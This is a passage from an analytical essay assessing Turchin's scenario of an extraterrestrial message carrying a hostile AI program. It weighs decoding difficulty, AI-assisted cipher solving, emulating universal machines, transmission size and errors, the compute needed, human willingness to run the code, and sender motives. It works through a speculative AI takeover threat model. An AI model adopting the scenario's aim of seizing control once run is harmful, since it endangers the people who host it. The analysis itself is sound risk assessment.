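The philosophical version of the objection concerns the fourth task. People learn what words mean by living among those who use them, watching what they do and accepting correction. A recipient of an interstellar message has never observed the senders and cannot ask them anything. SETI researchers call this the incommensurability problem. *Asymmetric Communication* summarizes a theory by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann that has a similar implication. The theory holds that communication occurs only if the receiver understands, and that without understanding there is only noise.

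Research on animal calls gives some reason to doubt that receivers could decode an alien message. McConnell describes how Con Slobodchikoff's team learned to interpret the alarm calls of prairie dogs by varying who walked through the colony and in what color of shirt, and noting how the calls changed. They found distinct calls for humans, coyotes and dogs, with modifiers for features such as height and shape. Nobody has managed to match the calls of whales and dolphins to specific meanings, partly because it is hard to observe what the animals are doing when they call. Aliens would not even share a planet or much of their biology with us, as whales do.

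McConnell thinks the comparison with whales fails because whales are not trying to teach us anything, while the sender of a deliberate message can design it to teach its receivers.

The mathematician Hans Freudenthal published the first full attempt at such a course in 1960. His language Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, introduces numbers as groups of pulses, then uses examples to teach signs such as "equals", "greater than" and "plus". Later lessons are conversations between two imaginary characters, Ha and Hb, meant to teach the reader about behavior. Fitzpatrick admired these conversations about mathematics and, according to CosmicOS's *Reboot* (2014), wondered what conversations about programs could convey.

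*Coding for contact* sets out the lessons in Fitzpatrick's message, CosmicOS. They go from arithmetic and logic to conditional statements, lists and the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and then to chemical elements and simulated logic circuits. Fitzpatrick plans to use programs in which simulated objects and characters act out what the senders mean. The message is 303,242 symbols long and uses four distinct symbols, so it amounts to about 76 kilobytes. Even at the 100 digits a second that Turchin considers, it would arrive in under two hours. It compresses to 25 kilobytes, about a third of its size, so it contains a lot of repetition, which a compressed message would lack.

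The philosopher's difficulty also applies to the individual lessons, because a finite list of examples fits more than one rule. McConnell offers eight lines to teach a sign for addition, among them 1 ? 1 = 2, 2 ? 2 = 4 and 3 ? 1 = 4. None of the eight results is larger than 4, so the lines fit both "add the two numbers" and "add the two numbers, but never go above 4". A ninth line, 3 ? 4 = 7, would eliminate the second rule, but no number of examples can eliminate every alternative. In practice people choose the simplest rule and see whether it keeps working, as they do in science, and a long message gives them thousands of chances to find out that they were wrong.

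*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a trial in which Michael Busch wrote a message for Rachel Reddick to decode. The message was about 75,000 bits long, had no pictures and used a language of the same general type as Lincos. Busch deleted the first 10 to 20 percent to imitate a late detection, and about 2 percent of the rest to imitate gaps in reception. Reddick noticed that two strings were much more common than the others, occurred almost equally often and, when adjacent, always appeared in the same order. She correctly took them for closing and opening brackets. Between brackets she found identical strings on either side of another string, which had to mean "equals". From there she decoded arithmetic, then physics, chemistry and a description of the solar system. She needed about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper.

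Reddick had the most trouble with the step from mathematics to physics, where the shared-context argument predicts difficulty because symbols start to refer to things in the world. Busch addressed this by beginning with pure numbers that any physicist should recognize, such as the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's, about 1,836. The test was not very strict, because Reddick was a physicist, she knew the Sun's composition beforehand, and Busch had warned her that the message did not use the usual picture grid. Five undergraduates tried the same message for up to an hour each. Three identified the brackets, and two of those three got as far as "equals".

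People have long disputed whether pictures or languages would work better. At a 1971 Soviet-American conference in Byurakan, Armenia, a Soviet delegate argued against artificial languages because recipients would first have to learn them. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books* (2019), the delegate proposed sending something self-evident, such as a drawing of a cat. Busch and Reddick avoided pictures because humans may be biased toward reading them. A message can use both. Smithsonian Magazine's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer* shows that the first page of the Cosmic Call, the transmission from Ukraine that also carried the chatbot Ella, presents each number as a group of dots, in binary, and as a symbol.

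Skeptics answer that every such design assumes too much about its readers. Weird Things' *the trouble with an alien-human dictionary* (2011) makes this objection to human transmissions, including CosmicOS. It argues that even simple binary messages depend on how alien astronomers think about computers and information. The objection applies equally to an alien designing a message for us. Still, both sides would have needed much of the same physics and engineering to build radio telescopes, and lessons can start from that shared knowledge.

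The protection offered by the shared-context argument depends on what the message contains. McConnell expects people to understand descriptions of physical objects and processes, but to struggle with the senders' emotions and inner lives. A programming language would be among the easier things to understand. According to McConnell, it needs only brackets, arithmetic, comparisons, branching, a way to read and write memory, and a way to define functions. None of these refers to anything outside mathematics and the machine. The receivers could therefore learn to read a program's instructions without knowing what the program was for or understanding most of the senders' culture.

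The argument is stronger against Turchin's bait. To promise a cure for a human disease, the senders would have to know something about human bodies and find a way to express the offer. A distant sender would probably have to rely on diagrams of machines or physical processes, or on the receivers' curiosity.

### Senders who want to be understood

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, expected aliens to send messages in a code designed to be as clear as possible. He called this "anticryptography" (quoted in Coyne 2021, *cryptography for space aliens*). It would be as useful to a hostile sender as to a friendly one.

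Shostak's comparison with Marconi and digital television is thus a poor guide to deliberate messages. Broadcasters compress their signals for receivers that already contain the decoder, and don't try to make them readable to anyone else. Marconi would have had a much better chance of decoding 1,679 slow pulses that formed a picture. The comparison works well for leakage, which is signals that aliens send each other and we happen to overhear. We might well never be able to read an intercepted program, but its senders would not have written it to attack us.

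Writing that was not meant for strangers can be hard to decode, even when the writers were human. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) recounts more than a century of attempts to read the Indus script, which appears on small stone seals some 4,000 years old and came with no lessons for outsiders.

A sender who wants to be understood may still fail, because it cannot test its lessons on a human pupil and revise the ones that don't work. It can, however, repeat the material and explain the same ideas in several ways, which only takes more transmission time. Busch repeated his content three times on average. This makes decoding fairly likely for a long message from a patient sender who understands teaching, though no experiment on Earth can measure how likely.

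### What AI changes

Garrett writes that decipherment might prove easier than people have supposed, now that large language models exist. Recent work on historical ciphers seems to support this. In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported that general-purpose AI systems had produced dozens of new solutions (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to the report, the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains a list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

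A cipher in a known language is much easier to solve than an alien text, because the solver can recognize the right key when it produces readable sentences instead of gibberish. The simplest kind of cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another, has 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, possible keys, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but in ordinary English it carries only about 1.5, because spelling and grammar make the text predictable. Each letter of the cipher therefore contributes about 3.2 bits toward ruling out wrong keys, and fewer than 30 letters are usually enough to leave only one. If the language is unknown, the solver has no list of permissible words to check an answer against.

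Human ciphers also come with context that can help solve them. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model took 44 minutes to solve a puzzle of two lines of 32 numbers by the seventeenth-century writer Thomas Urquhart. The decisive clue was in the book, where the cipher follows 32 numbered petitions whose endings express wishes. (Some readers of Schneier's blog have questioned whether the cipher appears in the original edition.) In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) comments that AI is good at problems that require a lot of searching and testing. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) likewise considers it most important that a solution can be clearly proven or disproven. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because too little relevant data exists.

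AI should help a great deal with the early lessons of an alien message, where proposed readings can be tested quickly. Arithmetic takes the place of a known language, since a decoder can check whether a reading of the signs makes all the equations true. Guesses about picture widths and decompression procedures are also quick to test, but interpretations of statements about the senders' history or intentions are not.

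For that kind of content, Garrett worries more about false success than about failure. A system trained only on human languages, mathematics and images may impose familiar interpretations on data that do not support them. Its output could be fluent and consistent but owe more to its training than to the signal. People are prone to the same mistake. One of Heller's contestants pointed out that the pages were 359 pixels wide, and that 359 is the largest prime number below 360, the number of degrees in a circle. Heller had not intended this. National Geographic reported on December 4, 2026 that a new claim to have decoded the Indus script had started a controversy among researchers. That script comes from a human civilization whose cities archaeologists have excavated. Garrett notes that with an alien text, even claims that experiments could test might take years to check.

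False readings make an alien attack less likely, because a program that an AI system has made up is not the sender's program. But acting on a false reading is a hazard even without hostile aliens, and Garrett lists it among the more immediate risks of a detection. He also expects states and companies to compete to decode a message first, which would reward speed over care.

### The cost of relying on this objection

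A skeptic can make the risk from decoded messages as small as they like by assuming that decoding is hard enough, but the same assumption removes most of what people hope to gain from listening. If nobody can ever read an alien program, it is doubtful that anyone could read an alien treatise on physics, which needs the same arithmetic and logic as well as many references to the world. Listeners would still learn that another civilization exists, which Garrett rightly considers profoundly significant, but they could learn that from a beacon without decoding anything.

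A reader of Centauri Dreams proposed a partial escape from this dilemma in a comment on McConnell's essay about alien programs. If a message contained both plain and compressed material, people could study the plain part and leave the rest alone. If all of it were compressed, it would probably remain a mystery. This would preserve the pictures and elementary lessons at little risk, although with savings like 66 to 1, a sender would probably compress most of the content. The protection would then depend on everyone with a copy of the message and its introductory lessons choosing to leave the compressed part unread.

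## Whether a decoded program could be run on human computers

A program decoded from an alien message would not run on any human computer as it stands, because the senders wrote it for a different machine. Amos, Leech and other computer specialists emphasized this mismatch, and it is a nearly decisive argument against a virus. It is a weak objection if people want to run the program, because the message can describe a very simple universal machine and a programmer can write an emulator for it in an afternoon. It is harder to say whether a capable AI would be small enough to send over an interstellar link, who would have the computing power to run it, and whether those people would start it.

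### A computer in a few lines

A Turing machine works on a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. It reads one cell at a time and is always in one of a few internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule determines what to write in the cell, which way to move and which state comes next. The machine below adds one to a binary number. It has a single working state and starts at the last digit.

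| Symbol in the cell | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move one cell left and continue |
| 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Blank | 1 | Stop |

If the tape holds 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the 0 before them to 1, then stops, leaving 1100 (twelve) on the tape.

This machine can do only one job. A universal machine also has a short table of rules, but part of its tape holds another machine's table, written in symbols. The universal machine looks up what the other machine would do next, does that on another part of the tape, and repeats. It can do a different job if the tape holds a different table. Its own table never has to grow, because all the complexity of a program goes onto the tape.

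*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys how short such tables can be. One of Neary and Woods's own machines has four states, five symbols and 17 rules. For each of the 20 combinations of state and symbol, the table lists one of 40 possible actions or none, so about 107 bits are enough to specify the whole table. Sending them at 100 bits a second takes about one second. The machine also needs a fixed pattern repeated endlessly along one side of the tape, which the sender would have to specify too. Rule 110, which is simpler still, operates on a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbors read 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise it becomes 1. With suitable repeating patterns on both sides, this row can carry out any computation.

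The drawback is speed. For forty years the smallest universal machines seemed to be exponentially slow, so that imitating 100 steps of another machine might take about 2^100 steps. *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* then proved that the slowdown is only polynomial. Neary and Woods describe slightly larger machines that need roughly t² steps to imitate t steps. Complexity theorists call that efficient, but it is still very slow in practice. A large language model needs more than a billion operations to produce a single word, and imitating even a billion steps would take about 10^18 steps. Turchin expects a modern computer to emulate trillions of operations a second, which is generous, since a Turing machine takes its steps one after another and a processor core runs through only a few billion cycles a second. At a billion steps a second, 10^18 steps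 take 32 years.

### From the simplest machine to a usable one

Nobody would run an alien AI directly on a minimal computer, so Turchin suggests sending the program in two stages. A short loader runs on the minimal computer and produces a compiler or the description of a faster computer, which is then used to run the main program.

McConnell would skip the primitive machine. In his scheme, the senders would teach a small, hardware-independent programming language, similar in kind to Python, and the receivers would write an interpreter for it. Even short programs could convey a lot. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the 1,000 most significant objects in the senders' planetary system would need less than 100 kilobytes, including about 50 bytes for each object's position and velocity. At 100 bits a second, it would arrive in a little over two hours.

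The senders could also define each operation in terms of logic gates, which would leave less room for misunderstanding. Small misunderstandings matter because two interpreters that round fractions differently can give quite different results after a billion steps. A careful sender would include test programs with their correct results, so the receivers could find mistakes in their interpreter before running a long program.

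One reader of McConnell's essay, who had written scientific software for over 13 years, saw no prospect of coping with unknown languages and alien hardware, having often struggled to maintain code that colleagues had written recently. Another reader answered that security analysts regularly work out what malicious software does, even when its authors have tried to prevent it. But the receivers could run a program without understanding it. They would need to understand only the machine it runs on, which may have 17 rules. McConnell compares this to opening a compressed photograph without knowing anything about compression. He also recognizes the danger that people might run programs without understanding how they work or what they are for.

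Turchin overstates how easily people would recognize code for a Turing machine without a blueprint. He argues that only a few variants are possible, but four states and five symbols alone allow about 10^32 tables. Most are useless, but many different universal machines exist, and the same string of digits is a different program on each. Without a readable description of the machine, the receivers would have to guess, much as Leech's virus writer does. The reply to the hardware objection therefore works only if people can decode the introductory lessons.

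### Program size and the speed of the link

At 100 bits a second, a year of uninterrupted reception delivers about 3.2 gigabits, or 0.4 gigabytes. The link that Carrigan assumed and Leech accepted is a thousand times faster. An example on Centauri Dreams falls between the two. It is a laser signal that existing detectors could easily pick up, with 20 colors and about ten pulses a second. The length of each pulse and the delay between pulses together encode about ten bits per pulse. If every color has its own pulses, the signal carries about 2,000 bits a second.

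Nobody knows how large a seed AI would have to be. In the earliest version of his argument, Turchin thought that hundreds of kilobytes might be enough. *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, a later draft, gives several megabytes as a cautious minimum, about 1 gigabyte as more probable and 30 gigabytes as too high. It also suggests 10 megabytes as a realistic size for the whole message. Turchin concludes that an attack is probable if the AI takes up gigabytes or less and implausible if it takes up petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

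| What the sender transmits | Size | At 100 bits/s | At 2,000 bits/s | At 100,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's "realistic" message | 10 megabytes | 9 days | 11 hours | 13 minutes |
| A program the size of the human genome | 6 gigabits | 2 years | 5 weeks | 17 hours |
| A language model with 70 billion parameters | 130 gigabytes | 330 years | 16 years | 4 months |
| A model with a trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1,000 gigabytes | 2,500 years | 130 years | 2.5 years |
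| The size Turchin finds implausible | 1 petabyte | 2.5 million years | 130,000 years | 2,500 years |

These times apply only if somebody is always listening. A single telescope that can observe the source for eight hours a day would take three times as long.

Turchin bases his estimates on the sizes of things that are not seed AIs, such as Windows 8 (about 1 gigabyte) and the code behind Google's services (about 30 gigabytes). Earlier guesses of this kind were far too low. According to *Xenology*, a reference work on extraterrestrial life, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky estimated that a message of only 10,000 to 100,000 bits might count as intelligent. An AI program by Terry Winograd took about a million bits, but it could discuss little beyond a simulated table of toy blocks.

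The most interesting comparison is the human genome, a compact description that develops into an intelligent being. At two bits each, its three billion base pairs take up about 750 megabytes. Centauri Dreams reports that Carrigan thought the genome's effective content was only 50 megabytes. Turchin estimates that the share responsible for the brain is 15 megabytes or less. However, a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it and a body to grow in, and a sender would have to replace whatever those contribute with additional code.

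Current language models are a better guide to what can be sent over a slow link. In a 2024 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*, Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed transmitting one to the stars. They expect current technology to send about 100 bits a second over interstellar distances. At that rate, Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, would take hundreds of years to send, but a few gigabytes would take less than 20. They suggest shrinking Llama to that size, without loss of performance, by storing each parameter with fewer bits. This is too hopeful, because 70 billion parameters fill almost 9 gigabytes even at one bit each. A smaller model would fit easily, though, so a program that can hold a conversation could be sent over an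 interstellar link within a human lifetime.

The data rate drops sharply with distance. Carrigan's figure of 100,000 bits a second is for a 1,000-kilowatt transmitter 50 light-years away. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the same equipment at 5,000 light-years would deliver about 10 bits a second, and a gigabyte would take 25 years. Turchin expects attacks to come from thousands or even millions of light-years away, since closer civilizations could send spacecraft.

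Turchin's proposals for sending data that far require engineering on the scale of stars. A civilization might send about 1 bit a second, or 4 megabytes a year, by flipping mirrors on a Dyson sphere, a shell of structures that captures a star's light. Or it might dim selected stars to draw a picture across its whole galaxy. Turchin estimates that a billion such stars would carry about a gigabyte, but at one bit per star they would carry only an eighth of that. He also suggests that a first signal could explain how to build a better receiver. The size objection is therefore strongest at the distances where Turchin expects most attackers to be.

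### Wrong bits

A few wrong digits can ruin a program, though they barely harm a picture. In the adding machine above, a single bit could distinguish "left" from "right". If that bit flips, the machine turns 1011 into 10101, giving twenty-one as the sum of eleven and one. In April 2010, Voyager 2, a space probe near the edge of the solar system, began sending science data that nobody could decode. Engineers traced the fault to one memory location where a 0 had turned into a 1, according to JPL's *Engineers Diagnosing Voyager 2 Data System* (2010). They reset the bit, and the data returned to normal in late May.

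An interstellar program would pick up many more errors than that. Carrigan's link has an error rate of 1 percent, which means 80 million wrong bits in a gigabyte. Turchin's remedy is to repeat the message. With three copies, the receivers can take a majority vote on each bit, and the vote goes wrong only if at least two copies are wrong in the same place. For an error rate p of 0.01, the probability is:

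3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

That still leaves 2.4 million wrong bits. Sending fifteen copies reduces the chance of any wrong bits in the gigabyte to about 1 in 200, if errors are random. But at 100 bits a second, sending them would take 38 years.

McConnell prefers Reed-Solomon codes, which spacecraft and storage discs use. These codes add numbers calculated from the data instead of repeating all of it. Suppose the sender wants to transmit the numbers 3 and 2. It treats them as the line y = 3 + 2x and sends the values of y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the receivers get 3, 5, 1 and 9, they can see that the 1 is off the line through the other three points and correct it to 7. Practical codes use more complicated curves and a special arithmetic, and they can also repair long gaps in reception. An ideal code could correct a 1 percent error rate while making the message only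 about 9 percent longer.

The receivers have to know the code. As with compression, senders can explain it in an introduction, and repeating the introduction many times adds little transmission time because it is short. Noise makes the transmission longer, but it doesn't prevent people from receiving a working program.

### The computing power a received AI would need

Critics of Turchin's scenario also object that a powerful AI would need far more computing power than a curious person owns. The strength of this objection depends on what the senders transmit. A language model consists of fairly short code and an enormous set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The senders could transmit both, so that the AI arrives already trained, or they could send a short program that must learn on Earth.

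Llama-3-70B illustrates the difference in computation between training a model and using it. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, while using the finished model takes two.

Training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

Use: 2 × 70 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token

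A home computer with a graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second would need about 2,000 years for the training. The same card could do the arithmetic for one token of the trained model in about a thousandth of a second, although it would lack the memory to hold the whole model. With present methods, then, a trained AI takes fairly little computation to run but is slow to send. An untrained one is quick to send, but the receiver would have to do the very large amount of computation needed to train it.

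A small seed would also need training data. Fifteen trillion tokens of text come to roughly 60 terabytes, which would take about 150 years to send even at Carrigan's rate. The seed would therefore have to learn mostly from material that people on Earth gave it or that it generated itself. Turchin mentions a 111-line chess program, about a kilobyte by his count, that beats most people, and suggests that it could improve by playing against itself. That method works in games like chess because the rules are short and complete, but a program cannot learn about human languages or institutions that way.

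Human learning suggests that a better seed could manage with much less computation than Llama needed. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, then it performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in the first twenty years of life, a tenth of what Llama's training took. A person also hears and reads far fewer words than Llama did. McConnell points out that an old civilization may have found much more efficient kinds of AI than ours. Still, a program as efficient as the brain would need 200 years on the home computer to do what a child does in twenty. The seed in Turchin's scenario has to be considerably more efficient than the brain, and nothing people have built so far is close to that efficient.

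Turchin doesn't require the program to have full human intelligence. He thinks it would only need to beat people in several kinds of contest and have superhuman expertise in astrophysics, electronics, computer science and game theory. Most of this knowledge is the same everywhere, so senders could train it into the program beforehand, though this would make the message longer. In the 2010s he had to defend the assumption that an ordinary computer program could be intelligent enough to matter, because writers such as Roger Penrose thought that minds need something more. That assumption is much easier to accept now that language models write software and carry out long tasks on ordinary digital hardware. Turchin adds that if an AI did need a quantum computer, the message could explain how to build one. But then people would have to construct an unfamiliar machine, and hardware would again be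 a serious obstacle.

The objection also weakens as computers get faster. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, performed at most 160 million operations a second and would have needed more than a billion years to train Llama. A data center with 10,000 modern AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could do it in under three weeks. People are building such data centers for their own AI, and they would run a received program equally well.

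### Whether anyone would run it

The arithmetic supports Turchin's prediction that somebody would run a widely shared program out of curiosity, as long as many people are able to do so. If each of n people independently has a probability p of running it, the probability that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one person in a million were reckless enough to run a decoded program, the chance that at least one of the two million people who downloaded the recordings from A Sign in Space would do so would be 86 percent. With ten thousand people it would be 1 percent. The result depends almost entirely on how many people have the message and what fraction of them are reckless, and nobody knows either number, but a large public release makes it hard to rely on everyone's restraint. A reader of Centauri Dreams similarly predicted in 2006 that people all over the world would soon decode and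 run a program from a public signal. McConnell expects anyone with an internet connection to be able to help analyze the message, and notes that individuals or small teams created many popular programming languages.

Skeptics can answer that n should count only people with sufficient hardware. This lowers n a great deal for a seed that needs 10^24 operations, since it excludes hobbyists, but hardly at all for a trained program of a few gigabytes, which millions of home computers could run. Volunteers might pool their machines to run the seed, as they did for SETI@home, but training an AI requires much more communication between computers than searching separate pieces of telescope data. The remaining candidates are governments, companies and rich individuals. Llama's training would take about 4.4 million hours on one of the modern chips above, which would cost about 9 million dollars at an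 assumed price of two dollars an hour. Many organizations could afford that, though few could spend it without several people knowing what it was for.

Such organizations might be too suspicious to run a decoded program. The 2005 blog post *Can we run an Alien AI?* considers a message that describes a computer architecture, followed by a long program that nobody can understand. It says that running the program would be very tempting, but that a debate would probably end in a refusal. That is plausible for a single decision made in public, but less so when many groups decide separately, because the program will be run if even one group is willing.

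Some serious people can already imagine good reasons to run an alien program. Garrett told Cooper that a civilization might send a large language model that "would give us huge insight into their world". Marchis and López-Francos want humanity to send such a model, and their plan makes sense only if the aliens who receive it are willing to run a stranger's program. Turchin himself would consider running one in some circumstances. If humanity otherwise had only a 1 percent chance of surviving, a program equally likely to save or destroy it would raise that chance fiftyfold. Pessimists might find this persuasive, whether or not their pessimism was justified.

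Rivalry would make it harder for countries to keep refusing to run the program. In Turchin's example, the Americans receive a message, promise not to run the program and beg other countries not to run it either. The other countries take the promise as a sign that the Americans have gained an advantage and want to keep it. Another reader of McConnell's essay, who rates the danger very low, thinks the real risk would come from individuals who deliberately break the rules. The reader compares them to the spies who passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union for reasons they considered noble, and would keep the public out of the work altogether.

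Suspicion might well delay the first run by years, but it is unlikely to prevent one indefinitely if many capable groups have the program. The objections about incompatible machines and transmission errors fail completely if humans help. Size is still a serious obstacle if the program is large, or if the sender is distant and lacks an enormous transmitter. Computing power is still a serious obstacle if the program is a small seed that has to learn nearly everything on Earth. To avoid both obstacles, a hostile sender would need an AI that fits into a few gigabytes and is dangerous soon after it starts. Human-made models of that size are much less capable than the largest ones, and nobody knows how much more capability a better designer could fit into the same space.

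## Whether a sender would have reason to attack by message

Even if a compact and dangerous program could exist, a sender would have to want power over planets it had never seen, choose a message over a spacecraft, and keep transmitting until a suitable victim appeared. The choice of a message is the hardest to explain, because a civilization that could write such a program could probably also build self-copying spacecraft.

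### What a sender could gain

Shostak objects that advanced aliens could do for themselves anything humans could do for them, which assumes an attacker wants human help. Turchin lists motives that have nothing to do with human abilities. A civilization might want to destroy future competitors while they are weak, or use up their planets before a rival does. It might want a base ready for its spacecraft, or survey probes that report from distant places. He also allows for motives that humans could not understand.

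One motive on the list is implausible because the message would take too long to send. Turchin suggests that a civilization might seek immortality by transmitting itself. He takes from Carrigan an estimate of 2.5 gigabytes for one person's memory and concludes that a few exabytes would hold everybody. Sending one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, would take 2.5 billion years at 100 bits a second, and 2.5 million years over the much faster link that Carrigan assumed.

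The other motives are reasons to want territory or to remove rivals. They explain why somebody might attack, but most would be equally good reasons to send ships.

### Whether old civilizations would be peaceful

Many SETI scientists have expected old civilizations to be peaceful, a view often associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) gives two arguments for this view. The first is that aggression is risky, so aggressive civilizations tend to die young and the long-lived ones have outgrown it. The second is based on a possible explanation for why no civilization has filled the galaxy. Perhaps exponential growth cannot last on that scale, and the survivors are civilizations that learned to manage with what they had. Such civilizations would not need Earth's resources. The paper acknowledges,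 however, that a civilization expanding as fast as it sustainably can might still destroy us.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov calls a similar idea exohumanism. Turchin describes it as the view that most civilizations become less violent toward their own members and toward alien life. People's care not to contaminate Mars might be an early sign of this. Turchin answers that scientists protect Mars because they want to study any life there. He also argues that cooperation within a civilization need not extend to outsiders, just as a fox's cells cooperate with each other while the fox eats mice.

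The fox is a fair reply to the argument from survival. A civilization that has lasted a long time has avoided destroying itself, which tells us little about how it treats others. Keith Cooper, the author of a book on SETI, points out in Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020) that a xenophobic civilization could be at peace with its own species, and that a dictatorship could enforce peace on a whole planet. Even generous aliens might be dangerous. Baum and colleagues suggest that a civilization that values everyone's interests equally might attack if it saw humanity as a threat or thought it could make better use of our resources. They also list a computer virus among the harms that aliens might cause unintentionally. Turchin similarly imagines a harmless research program that mutates and starts to spread like a cancer.

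His main reply is that "one defector is enough". Hippke and Learned likewise expect a mixture of good and bad civilizations, if any exist. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), writing about colonization in *Eternity in six hours*, find the assumption of uniform motives implausible even within one civilization. They note that utilitarians, space enthusiasts, religious groups or people fleeing oppression might set out even if everyone else preferred to stay home.

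This is a good answer to the claim that no hostile sender exists, but it does not show that hostile senders are common enough to matter. A lone defector would also have to escape its neighbors' control. The argument creates a difficulty for Turchin too, because if motives vary so much that somebody is bound to attack by message, somebody is also bound to send ships, and the ships might get here first.

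### An attempt to count malicious civilizations

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, tries to estimate how common malicious civilizations are by asking how likely humanity would be to invade an inhabited planet once it could reach one. He counts 51 countries that invaded another country between 1915 and 2022, and multiplies each one's share of the invasions by its share of world military spending. The products add up to about 5.1 percent. He divides this by the world's 195 countries to get a probability of 0.026 percent, with an upper limit of 0.028 percent.

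By his count, invasions have become 1.15 percent rarer each year over the past half century. He extends that trend over the 259.5 years he thinks humanity needs to become capable of traveling to nearby stars. He then applies the result to 15,785 civilizations, the upper limit of an earlier estimate for our galaxy.

0.028% × (1 − 0.0115)^259.5 ≈ 0.0014%

0.0014% × 15,785 ≈ 0.22 malicious civilizations

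The first step calculates the United States' share of invasions, which is 14 of 158, or 8.9 percent, rather than the probability of an invasion. If every country had invaded ten times as often, Caballero's starting figure would be the same, even though humans would be far more violent. Dividing by 195 is also hard to justify, because an alien planet would be in danger if any one capable country decided to attack. Without that division, the same method gives about 43 malicious civilizations instead of 0.22. The later steps extrapolate fifty years of data over the next 260 years and assume that all other species behave like ours.

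Caballero is mainly concerned with the danger of sending messages to other planets. He divides the 0.22 civilizations by 40 billion habitable planets to get the risk per planet contacted. The answer should be 5.5 × 10^-10 percent, but he prints a figure 100 times higher. He then compares this risk per message with the risk per year of a giant asteroid impact, although the two have different units.

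The estimate of 0.22 malicious civilizations covers only the Milky Way, so it would be little reassurance even if it were right. Turchin expects most attackers to live in other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes traveling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 0.22 per galaxy, those galaxies would contain more than half a million malicious civilizations.

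### Why not come in person?

Turchin published an early version of his argument on the discussion site LessWrong. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a sufficiently advanced AI should already be spreading at nearly the speed of light. Its self-copying probes would be the first sign of it, he argued, so nobody need fear "mere radiosignals". Another reader added that a smart AI would not risk revealing its intentions with a message that might fail.

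How close to the speed of light a probe can travel depends mostly on its brakes. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. Electromagnetic guns, powered by collectors around a star, fire it toward another galaxy. The guns stay at home, but the probe has to carry fuel for slowing down. If u is the effective speed of its exhaust and v the speed it must lose, the relativistic rocket equation gives:

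mass at launch ÷ mass on arrival = e^(artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c))

For a fusion rocket, the exhaust speed u is about 8.4 percent of the speed of light, c. Delivering 30 grams then requires about 14 tons at launch if the rocket must stop from 80 percent of c, and more than a billion tons if it must stop from 99 percent. An antimatter rocket, whose exhaust is much faster, would need only 3.2 kilograms to stop from 99 percent. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assign 50 percent of c to fission rockets, 80 percent to fusion and 99 percent to antimatter. They ignore possible aids such as magnetic sails, which would brake against a galaxy's magnetic field. But they regard their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest in the design. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond our local group of galaxies.

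Turchin replies that travel may be slower than Yudkowsky thinks, which would leave a region that the signal has reached and the ships have not. Suppose a civilization starts transmitting and expanding at the same moment, and its ships average a fraction b of the speed of light, including stops. After t years the signal fills a sphere of radius ct, and the ships fill one of radius bct. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so, if we neglect the expansion of the universe, the unoccupied share of the signal's sphere is:

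1 − b³

| Average speed of the ships | Share of the signal's sphere still unoccupied | Signal's lead over a distance of 2 million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 87.5% | 2 million years |
| 80% | 48.8% | 500,000 years |
| 90% | 27.1% | 220,000 years |
| 99% | 3.0% | 20,000 years |

Turchin concluded from the figure for 80 percent that attacking by message is about twice as effective as sending probes. The writer Gwern pointed out in the same discussion that a message has no effect on the billions of dead planets it passes, whereas a probe can use almost any of them. A message that reaches twice the volume therefore makes far fewer than twice as many conquests. A third reader suggested that an attacker could do both, since the message might capture a few extra planets ahead of the ships. Someone else objected that the signal would then warn any serious rival that the ships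 were coming.

The percentages in the table are shares of space, and the chance that we live in the unoccupied part can be higher. As Turchin notes, the expansion has probably destroyed everyone in its path, so survivors can only find themselves outside it. If the signal has reached a share s of all space, the chance that a surviving civilization lies within its range is:

s(1 − b³) ÷ (1 − sb³)

For ships at 99 percent of light speed, this is about 3 percent if the signal has reached half of space, and 21 percent if it has reached nine-tenths. Very fast ships therefore protect us less in a universe that attackers have nearly filled, but such a universe should contain a lot of visible engineering.

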